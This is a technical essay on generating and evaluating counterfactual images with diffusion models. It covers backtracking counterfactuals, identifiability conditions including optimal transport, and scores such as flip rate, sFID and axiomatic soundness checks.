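The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the noise values are 1, 1 and −1. For the counterfactual Y = 3, an intervention leaves X at 1 and raises Z to 3. Backtracking requires new noise values for which X + U_Y equals 3. If only U_Y changes, the result is the same as for the intervention. If only U_X changes, X becomes 2 and Z becomes 4. Splitting the change equally between them gives X = 1.5 and Z = 3.5.

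Choosing between these answers also requires a distribution over the new noise values given the old ones. If changes to U_X and U_Y are equally plausible, the equal split is the most likely answer. Data do not generally determine this distribution, so the modeller has to choose it.

A classifier's output has no noise term of its own, so any change in the output has to come from the image. If a generator G turns noise u into an image, Kladny and colleagues' version of backtracking looks for the new noise u' that

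minimises d(u', u) subject to f(G(u')) = y'.

This is the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed, except that it measures distance between noise codes instead of inputs. Kladny and colleagues conclude that counterfactual explanations are a special case of backtracking counterfactuals.

Guided denoising with a target model has the same aim but does not carry out this minimisation. In the scalar example, let G be DDIM without guidance, which maps the noise 1.02 to 2.5. The classifier's decision changes at zero, so the smallest sufficient change moves the noise, and with it the value, to just below zero. Guided denoising at scale 1 instead returns −0.98, which G would generate from the noise −0.19. This is further than necessary, and the classifier assigns the new class a probability of 98% there. The larger change may make the difference easier to see, but the result is not the closest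 counterfactual.

Kladny and colleagues compared interventional and backtracking counterfactuals on handwritten digits whose strokes tend to be brighter when they are thicker, because thickness influences brightness in the causal model. They asked what a digit would have looked like with brighter strokes. The intervention changed only the brightness and sometimes produced bright, thin digits unlike any in the data. Backtracking also made the strokes thicker. When they asked about thickness instead, both methods gave the same answer, because thickness has no causes in the model that backtracking could change.

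By the same reasoning, the distinction does not matter in Diff-SCM's two-variable model, where the class has no causes, but it does matter for a target model's output, which always has a cause.

Backtracking also requires less causal knowledge. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers show that the answer to a backtracking counterfactual depends only on how the exogenous noise determines the variables, not on which variable causes which. Explaining a bird classifier this way therefore doesn't require knowing how birds and branches are causally related. For the same reason, backtracking is a poor tool for learning about causes in the world.

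De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, object that full backtracking may be too permissive because it lets any part of the noise change, including parts unrelated to the question. They let the modeller choose which noise terms may change, while the rest stay exactly at their factual values. If the choice is too narrow, the requested output may be impossible to reach. With an image classifier, even that could be informative, because if no change to the background alone can flip the decision, the classifier doesn't rely on the background enough for it to decide this case.

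### Bias as an error and as a finding

The portraits with glasses show how an image can be a bad simulation but still a good explanation. If a target model for glasses also relies on wrinkles, guidance with its gradient adds wrinkles along with the glasses. The resulting image is wrong about how the person would look with glasses, but it reveals a shortcut that the model's developers would want to know about. A method that removed the wrinkles to satisfy the causal graph would hide that shortcut.

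The appropriate counterfactual therefore depends on the question. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* recommends backtracking for understanding, diagnosing or contesting a decision, and interventions for advice on how to obtain a better one. For example, an applicant who raises their income to get a loan may also end up with more savings, and the advice has to account for this. De Aguas and Jullum make the same distinction between diagnosis and action.

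A weakness of this defence is that guidance can add features the target model ignores. Suppose the target model recognises glasses perfectly and ignores wrinkles. Conditioning on its output at scale 1 would still give 90% old faces, because most people with glasses in the training data are old. The wrinkles would come from the diffusion model, even though that model has never received a class label. So wrinkles in a guided image do not prove that the target model uses them. A penalty on the distance from the factual image should reduce such additions, but the direct test is to change only the wrinkles and see whether the target model's output changes.

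### Intervening on attributes and recording the response

*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) introduces ImageCFGen, a method built around this kind of test. ImageCFGen intervenes on an attribute that causes the image, then records the classifier's output. The causal direction is right because the output is a consequence of the intervention. The classifier also has no part in making the image.

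The method combines a causal model of the attributes, such as age and hair colour, with an encoder E and a generator G. For an image x with attributes a, it works as follows:

1. Infer a code for everything else in the image from both the image and its attributes: z = E(x, a).
2. Set the chosen attribute to its new value and update the attributes downstream of it, which gives a_c. If youth influences grey hair, making a person older may also turn their hair grey.
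3. Generate the counterfactual image G(z, a_c).
4. Generate a reconstruction G(z, a) with the original attributes, and compare the classifier's answers to the two generated images.

The last step uses a reconstruction because the encoder and generator do not reproduce the original photograph perfectly. Comparing the counterfactual with the photograph itself would mix the effect of the attribute with the effect of reconstruction errors.

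Dash and colleagues applied this to a classifier trained to predict CelebA's "attractive" label. They found that it was biased with respect to skin and hair colour, but not wearing a necklace. They then used the generated pairs to retrain the classifier, with a penalty for treating the two images in a pair differently, and report that this removed the biases.

This audit, like Weng and colleagues' shortcut test, covers only attributes that someone has thought of and labelled. Guidance with the target model's own gradient might reveal an unexpected shortcut, which one could then test by intervention. The audit also relies on a causal graph, which Dash and colleagues assume is known, and on equations they estimate from data. They acknowledge that two causal models can match on all observations and interventions but still imply different counterfactuals.

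The choice of generator can also affect an audit's result. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates the causal model of the attributes from the step that renders the image. It proves that if two rendering methods both produce the requested attributes exactly, any measure based only on those attributes will be the same for both. But a target model receives the whole image. If one renderer also blurs the background or alters the lighting, the target model may respond to that change, and the audit would wrongly attribute the response to skin colour.

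## What must hold for the recovered noise to give the right counterfactual

Vishnubhatla and colleagues distinguish abduction from inversion, which papers on image counterfactuals often call by the same name. Abduction, the first step of Pearl's procedure, infers the exogenous noise of a declared causal model. Inversion uses a generator G(z, c), which turns a code z and a condition c (such as a label) into an image, and finds a code for which G(z, c) approximates the factual image. Abduction has whatever guarantees the causal model's assumptions provide, while inversion is a numerical procedure with no guarantees of its own.

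Inverting the generator is abduction when the generator is the causal model's equation for the image and was trained as part of that model. Solving x = G(z, y) for z is then the same kind of calculation as solving 2.5 = 2 + U for U. Inverting a pretrained text-to-image model is not abduction, because its code is not defined as the exogenous noise of a causal model.

Even a trained model recovers only the noise of its fitted equation, which may not be the noise of the process that produced the image. Among the methods that Vishnubhatla and colleagues compare, Diff-SCM recovers one noise map, while the method of Rasal and colleagues recovers a noise map, a semantic code and a sequence of guidance tokens. Since the methods recover different things from the same image, what is recovered depends at least partly on the model.

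### Five conditions

For a recovered code to give the right counterfactual, five things have to be true:

1. The causal graph is correct.
2. The exogenous noise of the image is independent of the image's causes.
3. The mechanism is invertible: for given causes, different noise always produces a different image.
4. The learned code is equivalent to the true noise.
5. The numerical inversion is accurate.

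No noising procedure can ensure that the graph is correct, the noise independent and the mechanism invertible, because these depend on how the images came about. If smiling opens the mouth but the graph leaves this out, the method treats the shape of the mouth as noise and tries to keep it. In the example of the portraits with glasses, age is correlated with glasses. Unless age is recorded, it is part of the noise, so the noise is not independent of the label. Ideal inversion with the label returns a code that is independent of the label, so the code cannot match this noise.

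Invertibility matters because inversion returns a single code. Suppose class 1 followed X = U² and class 0 followed X = U, with U standard normal. An observed 4 in class 1 could come from U = 2 or U = −2. Abduction gives each a probability of one half, so the class 0 counterfactual is 2 or −2, while inversion picks one of them. Similarly, a photograph of a large dog does not determine what is behind the dog, and replacing the dog with a smaller cat exposes some of that background. Deterministic inversion produces one version of it without indicating that others are possible.

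*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) gives the exact meaning of "equivalent" in the fourth condition. It proves that two invertible mechanisms produce the same counterfactuals if and only if an invertible function g, the same for all values of the causes, turns one mechanism's noise into the other's. A network may therefore return 3U + 1 instead of U, because generation undoes the change, but it must do so for both classes.

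The three noising procedures compare as follows, assuming a perfect network and a true mechanism that meets the first three conditions:

| Requirement | Random noising | Inversion without the label | Inversion with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code regenerates the factual image under its own label | No | No | Yes, apart from step errors |
| The code is independent of the label | Only at full depth, where nothing of the image is left | No | Yes |
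| The code is equivalent to the true noise | No | No | Only under further assumptions |

Inversion without the label fails to regenerate the image because generation uses a label. This is why the scalar example returned 3.02 instead of 2.5. Of the three methods, only inversion with the label can be abduction, and whether it is depends on the further assumptions.

### Why a good fit is not enough

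In the scalar example so far, X = 2 + U in class 1 and X = −2 + U in class 0. Now replace the equation for class 0 by

X = −2 − U.

U is distributed symmetrically around 0, so values in class 0 still follow a normal distribution with mean −2 and variance 1. No amount of observational data could distinguish the two models, and neither could a randomised experiment that set Y to 0, because both models give the same observational and interventional distributions. But for the case with Y = 1 and X = 2.5, abduction gives U = 0.5, and the counterfactual is now −2.5 instead of −1.5.

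If the flipped equation is the true one, the original equation does worse on average than a fresh draw from class 0 made without using the factual case. The original equation's error is 2|U|, which averages about 1.6, while the fresh draw's error averages about 1.1.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, use a similar example to warn against generative models that learn a causal mechanism by fitting observed data. They name Diff-SCM among the work that raises the problem. In their example, the cause T is a coin flip, U is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y = U when T = 1. When T = 0, one model has Y = U − 1 and the other has Y = −U. In both models, Y is then uniform between −1 and 0. If we observe Y = −0.2 with T = 0 and ask what Y would have been with T = 1, the first model gives 0.8 and the second gives 0.2.

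Flipping the sign of U in both classes would not have changed the counterfactual. With X = 2 − U and X = −2 − U, abduction gives U = −0.5 and the counterfactual is again −1.5. The counterfactual is wrong when the sign is flipped in only one class, because then no single function g relates the two models' noise.

### One dimension: monotone mechanisms

If U determined stroke thickness, a flip in one class would mean that the people who write the thickest 1s write the thinnest 7s, which would be strange. Assuming that the mechanism is monotone rules this out, because more noise then either raises the outcome in every class or lowers it in every class. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, and Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, show that if the outcome is a single continuous number and the noise is independent of the causes, monotonicity is enough for the data to determine every counterfactual.

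The reason is that a monotone mechanism preserves rank. If X rises with U in both classes, a case has the same rank within its class as its noise has among all noise values. Changing the class leaves the noise alone, so the rank stays the same too. Writing F_1 and F_0 for the cumulative distributions of the two classes, the counterfactual is

x* = F_0⁻¹(F_1(x)).

For x = 2.5 this again gives −1.5. Both distributions can be estimated from data, and the formula contains nothing else.

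Deterministic diffusion in one dimension also preserves rank, because two paths of the probability flow cannot cross. Inversion with the label therefore returns −1.5 whenever the network fits the data, even if the true counterfactual is −2.5. Whether rank should be preserved depends on the subject matter. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, compare assuming that it is to epidemiologists' assumption that there are no "defiers", people whom exposure to a risk factor would protect from the disease.

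Real networks do not invert perfectly, but the resulting counterfactual error can be bounded if the code is the same function of the noise in every class. The factual image x and its true counterfactual x* share their noise, so under this assumption they also share their code. Decoding that code under the new label therefore gives the reconstruction of x*, and the counterfactual error equals the reconstruction error of x*. If the reconstruction error is at most τ for every image, then so is the counterfactual error.

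Chao, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan proved a bound of this kind in 2023 for causal models that generate each variable with its own diffusion model. In the one-dimensional case, they derive the common code by assuming that the mechanism is monotone and that the code is independent of the causes.

The bound requires accurate reconstruction of x*, which nobody has observed, so testing reconstruction on the factual class alone is not enough. The bound also fails without the common code. For example, if the flipped equation is true but a network has learned the original one, the network reconstructs every case in both classes perfectly, yet its counterfactual for 2.5 is off by 1.

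### Many dimensions: rotations

When the noise has more than one number, the possible disagreements go beyond a change of sign. Suppose that the noise behind a handwritten digit consists of two independent standard normal numbers, one for slant and one for stroke thickness, and that both features are measured in standard deviations from the class average. For 1s, the first number sets the slant and the second sets the thickness. For 7s, the same could hold, or the noise could first be rotated by 90°, so that the first number sets the thickness and the negative of the second sets the slant. In both cases, slant and thickness are independent standard normal numbers among the 7s.

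Take a 1 that is one standard deviation more slanted than average and has average thickness. Without the rotation, its counterfactual 7 is equally slanted and has average thickness. With the rotation, the 7 has average slant and is one standard deviation thicker than average.

The same construction works for real images, whose distribution is far from normal, because diffusion gives them normally distributed codes. Start with a conditional diffusion model G(z, y) that fits perfectly and inverts exactly, and define a second model

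G'(z, y) = G(R_y z, y),

where R_y is a rotation that depends on the class. The standard normal distribution looks the same from every direction, so G' generates exactly the same distribution of images for every class. Its inversion is exact as well: encoding an image and regenerating it under the same label applies the rotation and then undoes it. Only the pairing between images of different classes changes.

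The change can be large. Suppose R_y is the identity for the factual class and rotates the code by 90° for the requested class. Two independently drawn codes with this many dimensions are also nearly always close to orthogonal, so the codes behind the counterfactuals of G and G' are about as far apart as those of two unrelated samples.

When the noise has several dimensions, invertibility alone therefore doesn't guarantee the right counterfactual, even with a correct graph and no confounding. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman give a general way to construct counterexamples. They conclude that one must also assume something about the form of the mechanism, and they propose estimating how wrong a fitted model's counterfactuals could be in the worst case.

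A recorded confounder can help. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that invertibility is enough to give the right counterfactual in many dimensions when a recorded variable Z accounts for all dependence between the noise and the causes, and Z influences the noise strongly enough. A rotation that leaves one bell-shaped noise distribution unchanged will generally distort the distributions for different values of Z, and this distortion would be detectable in the data.

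The result is hard to use for images. With d noise numbers, Z must take at least d + 1 values that affect the noise in sufficiently different ways. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, that is 196,609 values. The proof also requires derivatives with respect to the cause, so it applies to a cause that varies continuously, such as age, but not to a switch from one class label to another.

### The optimal-transport theorem

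De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues replace the missing notion of "increasing" with optimal transport, which here means moving one distribution onto another so that the average squared distance each point travels is as small as possible. Brenier proved in 1991 that, under fairly general conditions, exactly one map minimizes this distance, and that it is the gradient of a convex function. For a single number, the minimizing map is the increasing one, so optimal transport extends the one-dimensional case.

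Their theorem needs several assumptions:

- Nothing unrecorded influences both the image and its causes.
- The noise has as many dimensions as the image.
- The noise distribution is fixed in advance (they use a uniform distribution on a cube).
- For each value of the causes, the noise and the images have densities that stay between positive bounds on a convex region.
- For each value of the causes, the mechanism is the optimal-transport map from the noise to the images.

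The data then determine the map for each class. Running the original class's map backwards and the target class's map forwards gives the counterfactual, with no choice of coordinates or rotation left to make.

The density assumption fits photographs poorly. A convex region contains the average of any two images in it, so an equal blend of a cat photograph and a street photograph would have to be a possible photograph. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold and suggest adding a little noise to the data, which at least gives the images a density.

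The assumption about the mechanism matters more. Brenier's theorem shows that only one optimal map exists, but it does not follow that handwriting or photography works through that map. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise that their mechanism T is monotone in the sense that

⟨T(u₁) − T(u₂), u₁ − u₂⟩ ≥ 0,

where the brackets denote the inner product. Informally, if the noise moves in some direction, the image never moves backwards along that direction. This property is weaker than its one-dimensional counterpart. A rotation by 30° satisfies it too, since the inner product is then cos 30° times the squared length of u₁ − u₂. A class-dependent rotation by 30° therefore passes as monotone, fits the same data and gives different counterfactuals. What excludes it is the requirement that the map be optimal.

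One test of the theory used points on ellipses, where the correct answers are known. The cause is an angle, two noise numbers set the size of the ellipse, and the outcome is the point at that angle. Computing where a point would have been at every other angle traces the whole ellipse. With 50 network evaluations, an ordinary continuous flow, a close relative of a diffusion model, had an average error of 2.3%, and a flow trained to approximate optimal transport had 0.76%. With two evaluations, the errors were 33.6% and 1.06%. The optimal transport flow lost less accuracy because its paths are straighter and need fewer steps.

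De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe the ordinary flow as representative of Diff-SCM. But their flow receives the cause during inversion, unlike Diff-SCM's, so the result is better evidence about inversion with the label than about Diff-SCM.

Breaking one assumption at a time in this test gave very different counterfactual errors. The training method pairs noise draws with data points so that the total distance between them is small. If a batch mixes several angles, this pairing also makes the noise depend on the angle, which breaks the assumption that the noise is independent of the cause. The counterfactual error then rose to 47%, although the flow still reconstructed the original points well. Adding fresh noise during abduction gave an error of 3.1%, and a guidance scale of only 1.25 gave 9.8%.

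The true mechanism in this experiment multiplies each noise number by a positive factor that depends on the angle, so it is by construction an optimal-transport map from the true noise. The experiment confirms that the method works when the central assumption holds, but it can't show that it holds for photographs. On chest X-rays, where nobody knows the true counterfactuals, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues stress that good scores on the usual checks do not establish causal validity.

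### The choice of noise distribution

In one dimension, normal and uniform noise give the same counterfactual, because ranks are the same under both. In many dimensions, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues write that the choice of noise distribution "induces an indeterminacy in counterfactual outcomes". They prove that a unique optimal map connects any two suitable noise distributions. But applying one optimal map after another does not generally give an optimal map, so two people who assume different noise distributions can each use optimal transport correctly and still get different counterfactuals.

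An example with two features shows this. Suppose the features are normally distributed in both classes and measured from each class's average. In class 1 the standard deviation is 3 horizontally and 1 vertically. Class 0 has the same shape turned by 45°, so its standard deviation is 3 along the rising diagonal and 1 across it. The observed case belongs to class 1 and lies at (3, 0).

With standard normal noise, the optimal map for class 1 triples the first number, so the noise is (1, 0). The optimal map for class 0 is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which maps this noise to the counterfactual (2, 1).

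Suppose instead that the noise has the same distribution as class 1. The optimal map for class 1 then leaves every point unchanged, so the recovered noise is (3, 0). The map for class 0 is the optimal map from class 1 to class 0, and it sends the case to about (2.18, 1.46). Both models fit the data perfectly, and in both, each class has an optimal mechanism.

This example also exposes a gap in the claim that such counterfactuals preserve order. The main theorem is that the map from factual to counterfactual cases is strictly monotone, but the proof uses a specially weighted inner product. In an appendix remark, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues guarantee ordinary monotonicity only under further conditions, such as when the derivative matrices of the two steps commute (their product is the same in either order). With standard normal noise, the map in the example happens to be monotone in the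 ordinary sense at a stretch of 3 but not at a stretch of 6, where some pairs of cases differ in one direction while their counterfactuals differ partly in the opposite direction.

### Are diffusion codes already optimal-transport codes?

Vishnubhatla and colleagues point out that the optimal-transport condition must be imposed during training and cannot be added to a pretrained generator. This limitation would matter less if ordinary diffusion inversion were already an optimal-transport map.

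Khrulkov, Ryzhakov and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport*, argued that exact inversion is very nearly the optimal transport map from the data to standard normal noise. They proved that it is the optimal map when the data are normally distributed. If such data have mean a and covariance matrix Σ, exact inversion turns x into Σ^(−1/2)(x − a). In the example with two features, inversion with the label therefore gives exactly (2, 1), the answer for standard normal noise.

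For other distributions they relied on numerical tests. They generated 100 random densities in each of 2, 3 and 7 dimensions, drew points from them, and calculated each point's code by solving the probability flow numerically. They then compared the total squared distance between the points and their codes with the smallest total possible under any pairing of the same points and codes. The relative difference never exceeded about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. The totals also matched to within rounding error for sets of 500 photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals.

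These tiny differences are weaker evidence that the map is optimal than they look. The comparison checks whether exchanging codes among the sampled points would lower the transport cost. If no exchange does, the difference is zero up to rounding, even if the map is visibly different from the optimal one. For example, suppose a map turns 500 vectors of Gaussian noise by 30°, each vector having as many numbers as a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. Each rotated vector is still much closer to its original than to any of the other 499, so the map would pass the test. Yet such a rotation changes counterfactuals when it affects only one class. Khrulkov and colleagues call the exact agreement on photographs unsurprising, given so many dimensions and so few samples.

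Lavenant and Santambrogio (2022) proved that the conjecture is false in general in *The Flow Map of the Fokker-Planck Equation Does Not Provide Optimal Transport*. Tanana (2017) had already found that a closely related map differs from the optimal one in *Comparison of transport map generated by heat flow interpolation*.

The proof supposes that inversion is optimal for a distribution and for all its noised versions. At every point, the matrix of second derivatives of the log density would then have to commute with the derivative matrix of the encoding map. Lavenant and Santambrogio construct a smooth distribution in two dimensions for which this fails at the origin. Apart from terms that do not affect the result, the two matrices there are

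(24 0; 0 0) and (0 1; 1 0),

with a semicolon between rows. Multiplying them gives (0 24; 0 0) in one order and (0 0; 24 0) in the other. So inversion cannot be optimal for every noised version of this distribution. The condition does hold for normal distributions, for distributions that look the same in every direction around a centre, and for those whose coordinates are independent.

Khrulkov and colleagues reply that the two maps differ at only one point and that their numerical test shows no difference for this example either. The first claim can't be right, because two continuous maps that differ at one point also differ in a neighbourhood of it. But the neighbourhood may be small and the difference slight. Lavenant and Santambrogio accept that the map may be almost optimal and leave open how large the difference can be.

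If diffusion codes are nearly optimal for each class, inversion with the label approximately follows the theorem of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues with standard normal noise. Some generated images support this. Khrulkov and colleagues trained separate diffusion models on cats, dogs and wild animals and gave all three the same codes. In most cases the resulting animals had similar poses and textures, although the models shared no training data. A single model conditioned on different ImageNet labels also carried texture from one class to another, for instance between a rooster and a pizza. BigGAN, a generative adversarial network, did not behave this way.

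One would expect a map that minimises squared distances between pixel values to pair images with similar colours and textures. It is much less clear that holding a photograph's exogenous noise fixed should preserve them. If the dog in a picture had been a cat, the garden should stay the same, but nothing about the causal process requires the cat to have the dog's colours. Khrulkov and colleagues remark that squared pixel distance seems poorly suited to visual data and suggest a diffusion process based on higher-level features. Such a process would pair cats with dogs differently and so produce different counterfactuals from the same photographs.

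## Checking a generated counterfactual

Researchers almost never have a true counterfactual image to compare with a generated one. Shpitser and Pearl point out in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* that counterfactual statements are difficult to test because they refer to hypothetical states that often contradict the known facts. Synthetic data are an exception, because researchers can compute the true counterfactual from the equations that generated the data. For photographs and scans, they check properties that a good result should have, using one set of scores for explanations of a classifier and another for causal claims.

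### Scores for explanations

The flip rate is the share of generated images x_i^CF to which the target model f gives the requested class y_i':

FR = (1/N) · Σ_i 1[f(x_i^CF) = y_i'],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An adversarial perturbation counts as a full success. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) therefore adds a non-adversarial rate, the number of true flips divided by the number of all flips. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a flip counts only if an independently trained classifier reproduces it.

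The classifier being explained can assign far more of the generated images to the requested class than other classifiers do. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, used DVCE's guidance on 300 ImageNet photographs to explain several classifiers. ConvNeXt assigned 95% of the images generated to explain it to the requested class, while four other trained classifiers did so for 28% to 54% of the same images. Without the robust model that DVCE mixes in, the rates were 83% for ConvNeXt and 1% to 20% for the other four.

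Such disagreement does not always mean that the method has failed. As Väth and colleagues note, the target model may rely on features that are not essential to the class. The non-adversarial rate would count a counterfactual as a failure if it changed a shortcut that only the target model uses, but as a success if it changed a shortcut that all the classifiers learned from the same data.

Closeness is usually a pixel distance,

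L_p = (Σ_j |x_j − x_j^CF|^p)^(1/p),

with p equal to 1 or 2. Suppose the 196,608 numbers in a colour image lie between 0 and 1. Brightening all of them by 0.01 is invisible, but gives L_1 = 1,966. Changing 2,000 numbers around the mouth by 0.5 gives only 1,000. With L_2 the order reverses, at 4.4 for the brightening and 22.4 for the mouth. Both distances also count fine detail that a person would ignore, such as the texture that LDCE's autoencoder fills in.

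Feature distances compare a trained network's responses to the two images. LPIPS does this patch by patch, and lower values mean the images look more alike. S³ is the cosine similarity between two feature vectors, so higher values mean greater similarity. These measures match human perception better, but they cannot distinguish a careful edit from a failed one. In the comparison of LDCE with ACE, Farid and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.83 between S³ and flip rate, so runs that stayed closer to the originals tended to flip fewer images.

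FID measures realism for a whole set of images. With μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of a network's features,

FID = ‖μ_F − μ_CF‖² + Tr(Σ_F + Σ_CF − 2(Σ_F Σ_CF)^(1/2)),

where F marks the factual images. Unedited copies have an FID of zero, and images with barely visible changes score nearly as well. To reduce this bias, Jeanneret and colleagues introduced split FID (sFID) with ACE. They generate counterfactuals for one half of the images, compare them with the originals in the other half, and average over ten such splits. The change can reverse a ranking. For edits of age on high-resolution faces, one version of ACE had a better FID than DiME (16.4 against 18.7) but a slightly worse sFID (28.2 against 27.8).

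Even sFID favours small changes, because an unedited copy is still a real photograph. Researchers usually compute both scores only on images that successfully flip the classifier's prediction. This excludes unedited copies but not adversarial perturbations, which can score well on flip rate, closeness and realism at once.

COUT measures how few pixels the flip needs. Starting from the factual image, one inserts the counterfactual's pixels in batches, beginning with those that changed most, and records the target model's probability f_y for each class. The area under the curve for class y over T steps is

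AUPC(y) = (1/T) · Σ_t ½ [f_y(x^(t)) + f_y(x^(t+1))],

and COUT is the area for the requested class minus the area for the original class. If the prediction switches completely after a quarter of the pixels, COUT is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If it switches after three quarters, COUT is −0.5, although the final image is a successful flip. The partly edited images are collages unlike any photograph, and the target model alone judges them, so a small adversarial patch could score very well.

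Another common score for faces counts how many attributes changed, and lower is supposed to be better. Jeanneret and colleagues objected, in their work on DiME, that this penalises a method for revealing correlations that the classifier has learned. They proposed the correlation difference. Let O_a(x) be a separate classifier's yes-or-no answer for attribute a, and M_q(x) the image after an edit of attribute q. The change in a is

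δ_a(x) = O_a(M_q(x)) − O_a(x).

The correlation difference is then

CD = Σ_a |c_qa − c_qa^M|,

where c_qa is the correlation between the two attributes' labels in the data, and c_qa^M is the correlation between δ_q and δ_a over the successful edits. For smiles, DiME changed 3.72 attributes on average and an earlier method, DiVE, changed 4.63, but their correlation differences were almost equal, at 2.30 and 2.36.

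This score's weakness is that c_qa describes the data rather than the target model. If glasses and age are correlated in the portraits, an edit that adds wrinkles along with glasses improves the score even when the target model ignores wrinkles.

None of these scores replaces human evaluation. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared automated scores with human ratings of the same explanations, though not specifically for images. The relationships were generally weak and varied between data sets, and combining more scores often predicted the human ratings less well.

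### Scores for causal claims

Galles and Pearl described counterfactuals by properties that hold in every structural causal model. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) turned three of these properties into image scores. C(x, y, y') denotes a method's output when the image is x, its causes have the values y, and the requested values are y'.

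- Composition means that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. The score is d(x, C(x, y, y)), the distance between the image and the result of a null edit.
- Reversibility rules out several solutions caused by feedback loops. For an invertible mechanism, it implies that an edit followed by its reversal returns the original. The score is d(x, C(C(x, y, y'), y', y)).
- Effectiveness means that a variable set to a value takes that value. The score is d_k(P_k(C(x, y, y')), y'_k), where P_k is a predictor that estimates the k-th cause from the image. For classes, researchers usually report the predictor's accuracy.

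Monteiro and colleagues use the average difference in pixel intensity as the distance d. It is easy to interpret, and a learned distance would introduce errors from its own training data.

The three scores were tested on coloured handwritten digits. Two deliberately useless methods show why all three are needed. One returns the image unedited, and the other generates a new image of the requested digit without using the original.

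| Method | Composition error | Digit accuracy after edit | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited copy | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.00 |
| Fresh sample | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 |
| Variational autoencoder | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 |

An unchanged copy of the image is perfect on two of the three scores. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) also raises this objection and concludes that the scores can't identify the better of two methods unless one is better on all three. In practice, improving one score often worsens another. On small face images, Monteiro and colleagues inferred either all 42 layers of a model's code from the factual image or only 8. With all 42, the composition error for smiles was 3.7 and the effectiveness (an F1 score, at most 1) was 0.85. With 8, the composition error rose to 20.9 and the effectiveness to 0.93.

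Measured effectiveness also depends on the predictor. Monteiro and colleagues trained one predictor on digits whose colour predicted their class almost perfectly and another on digits with random colours. For the same method, the measured digit accuracy was 54% with the first and 97% with the second, although the ranking of methods changed little. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for edits of fluid around the lungs, where the success rate for the same images ranged from 32.0% to 47.2% depending on the evaluator, but the comparisons between methods held. An effectiveness figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the predictor is named. If the predictor is the target model that guided the edit, the figure is the flip rate.

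### Wrong images with good scores

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) calls these axiom-based scores necessary but not sufficient, and adds measures of realism and of unnecessary change, including counterfactual latent divergence. Counterfactuals can still have serious faults even if they score well on all of these measures.

A model can return much the same face for everyone, as Vishnubhatla and colleagues saw in one they trained from scratch on celebrity portraits. The faces had the requested attribute, so effectiveness was high. The identity score, measured as LPIPS distance from the original, didn't reveal the problem either, because the distances were about what one would expect if each counterfactual had been made for the person in the original. FID should worsen with the loss of variety, but it doesn't measure whether each face still belongs to the right person.

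Another simple test is to pair each generated face with a different person's original. If the average distance between the two images is hardly larger than for the correct pairs, the generated faces contain little information about the individuals. A much larger distance doesn't prove that they contain more, because keeping the background alone could produce it.

A model can also keep every individual distinct but give the wrong counterfactual. In the scalar example, if a network learns X = −2 + U for class 0 when the true mechanism is X = −2 − U, it gets perfect scores for composition, reversibility, effectiveness and realism, but its counterfactual for 2.5 is off by 1. The class-dependent rotations in the previous section also pass these four checks.

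More tests of this type could rule out a method but could not show that it has found the right model, because the axioms hold in every causal model, including the wrong ones. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a stricter form of composition, in which a sequence of interventions must produce the same image as a single direct intervention. For example, changing a 1 to a 7 and then to a 4 should give the same result as changing it straight to a 4. This test detects some inconsistent methods, but the rotated models pass it too.

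### An order of checks

A null edit is a sensible first check because it takes little compute and needs no judge. In the scalar example, inversion without the label turns 2.5 into 3.02, and repeating the null edit gives 3.42 and then 3.77. Repetition also reveals losses that build up more slowly. After ten null edits, the autoencoder in the table above had a composition error of 17.4, almost as large as a fresh sample's.

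Guidance makes it less clear what a null edit should be. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) runs DDIM inversion and regenerates the image without changing any attribute. Xia and colleagues consider composition ill-defined for guided sampling and do not report it. A practical solution is to run the null edit twice, once without guidance and once at the strength used for real edits, to see how much error the guidance adds.

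The next check is to make an edit and then reverse it. A model can fail this check badly even when it does well on the null edit. When Vishnubhatla and colleagues inverted brain scans and regenerated them without changes, the LPIPS distance from the originals was 0.05. The median distance was 0.15 after they enlarged the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled cavities), but the distance was 0.43 after they restored the ventricles to their observed volume.

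A failed reversal is evidence against a causal claim if the mechanism is invertible, but not necessarily against an explanation. For example, the smallest change that flips the classification of the case at 2.5 moves it to just below zero, and the smallest change that flips it back moves it to just above zero rather than back to 2.5.

If the method draws random noise, the third check is to run several seeds. The usual measure of diversity is the average LPIPS distance between the results for one image. DiME scored 0.213 and ACE 0.110, but Jeanneret and colleagues point out that some of DiME's variety comes from backgrounds that should not have changed. Looking at which changes recur across seeds is more informative than the diversity score.

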